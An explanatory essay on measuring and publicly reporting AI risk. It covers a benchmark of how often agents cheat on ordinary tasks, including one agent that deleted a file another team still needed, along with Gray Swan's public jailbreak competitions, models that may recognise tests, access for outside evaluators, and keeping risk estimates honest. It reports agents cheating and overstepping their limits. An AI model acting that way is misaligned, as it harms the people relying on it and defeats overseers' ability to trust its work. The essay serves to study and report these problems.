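One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Because one organisation gave all the models the same tasks, these rates are much easier to compare than figures from two companies' system cards.

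Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models in competitions, which supply new attacks for its tests. The tests need new attacks because a fixed list of jailbreaks would become useless once developers had blocked everything on it. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and got past the safeguards in 2.8% of them.

The tracker can't replace a count of real incidents. A model may recognise the scenarios as tests. Developers also now have a commercial reason to train against this kind of task, and that training could lower the published rates more than it lowers cheating in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which means outsiders can't check whether a particular scenario is fair. Testing each new release shows how models differ, but measuring a publication's effect on one model would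 require testing that model before and after.

### Name who could dispute the finding

Cotra complains that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The 90-day forecast can be checked this way if the right people have access to the evidence. For the fraud prompt, different people could check different parts of the forecast. An independent tester with the prompt and the model could confirm that the safeguard fails. Only someone with the developer's usage records could see how many people had tried the technique, and only banks or the police could confirm the losses. If a report names these people and says what access each has had, readers can see which parts nobody outside the developer has examined.

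The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. The paper recommends "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with the same access as an employee. Apollo Research has an interest in this recommendation because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is sound.

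Some leading companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. An evaluator who is allowed to look at everything for a week might still establish very little, so the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning. Evaluators who spend months in a company, however, may come to share its assumptions or hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement. Each additional person who sees the fraud prompt could also leak it.

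### Accuracy and consequences

A writer who thinks about a report's effects may be tempted to change its findings. Suppose the team's honest estimate for immediate publication is 6 incidents instead of 10. That is still worse than 4, but the managers want to publish this week, and they would be more likely to wait for the repair if the report gave the estimate as 10. Writing 10 might prevent some fraud, but it would be a lie, and it would make the team's next estimate less credible.

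Commercial pressure usually works the other way. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with a culture of "no bad news", where people hide risks or knowledge of them stays scattered. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail. Kroll and colleagues also warn that risk management can become a ritual performed for its own sake, and a developer could follow every step in this section without using the results in any decision.

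The best protection is probably to have different people estimate the risk and decide what to publish. The testers write their estimates first and lodge a dated copy with an outside body. Someone else then decides when to publish and which details to leave out. That person should consider the consequences of publishing, to avoid releasing the fraud prompt before the repair, but has no authority to change the estimates.

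This doesn't remove the temptation entirely, because the testers know what their managers will do with a high figure. A developer could also mislead readers by publishing only the estimate of 2 incidents, which is true but hides how dangerous the weakness had been. After the repair, the estimates for the other decisions give attackers little help, so the developer can publish those too. If the public report gives 10 where the testers wrote 6, the outside body can compare it with the dated copy and ask who changed the number.
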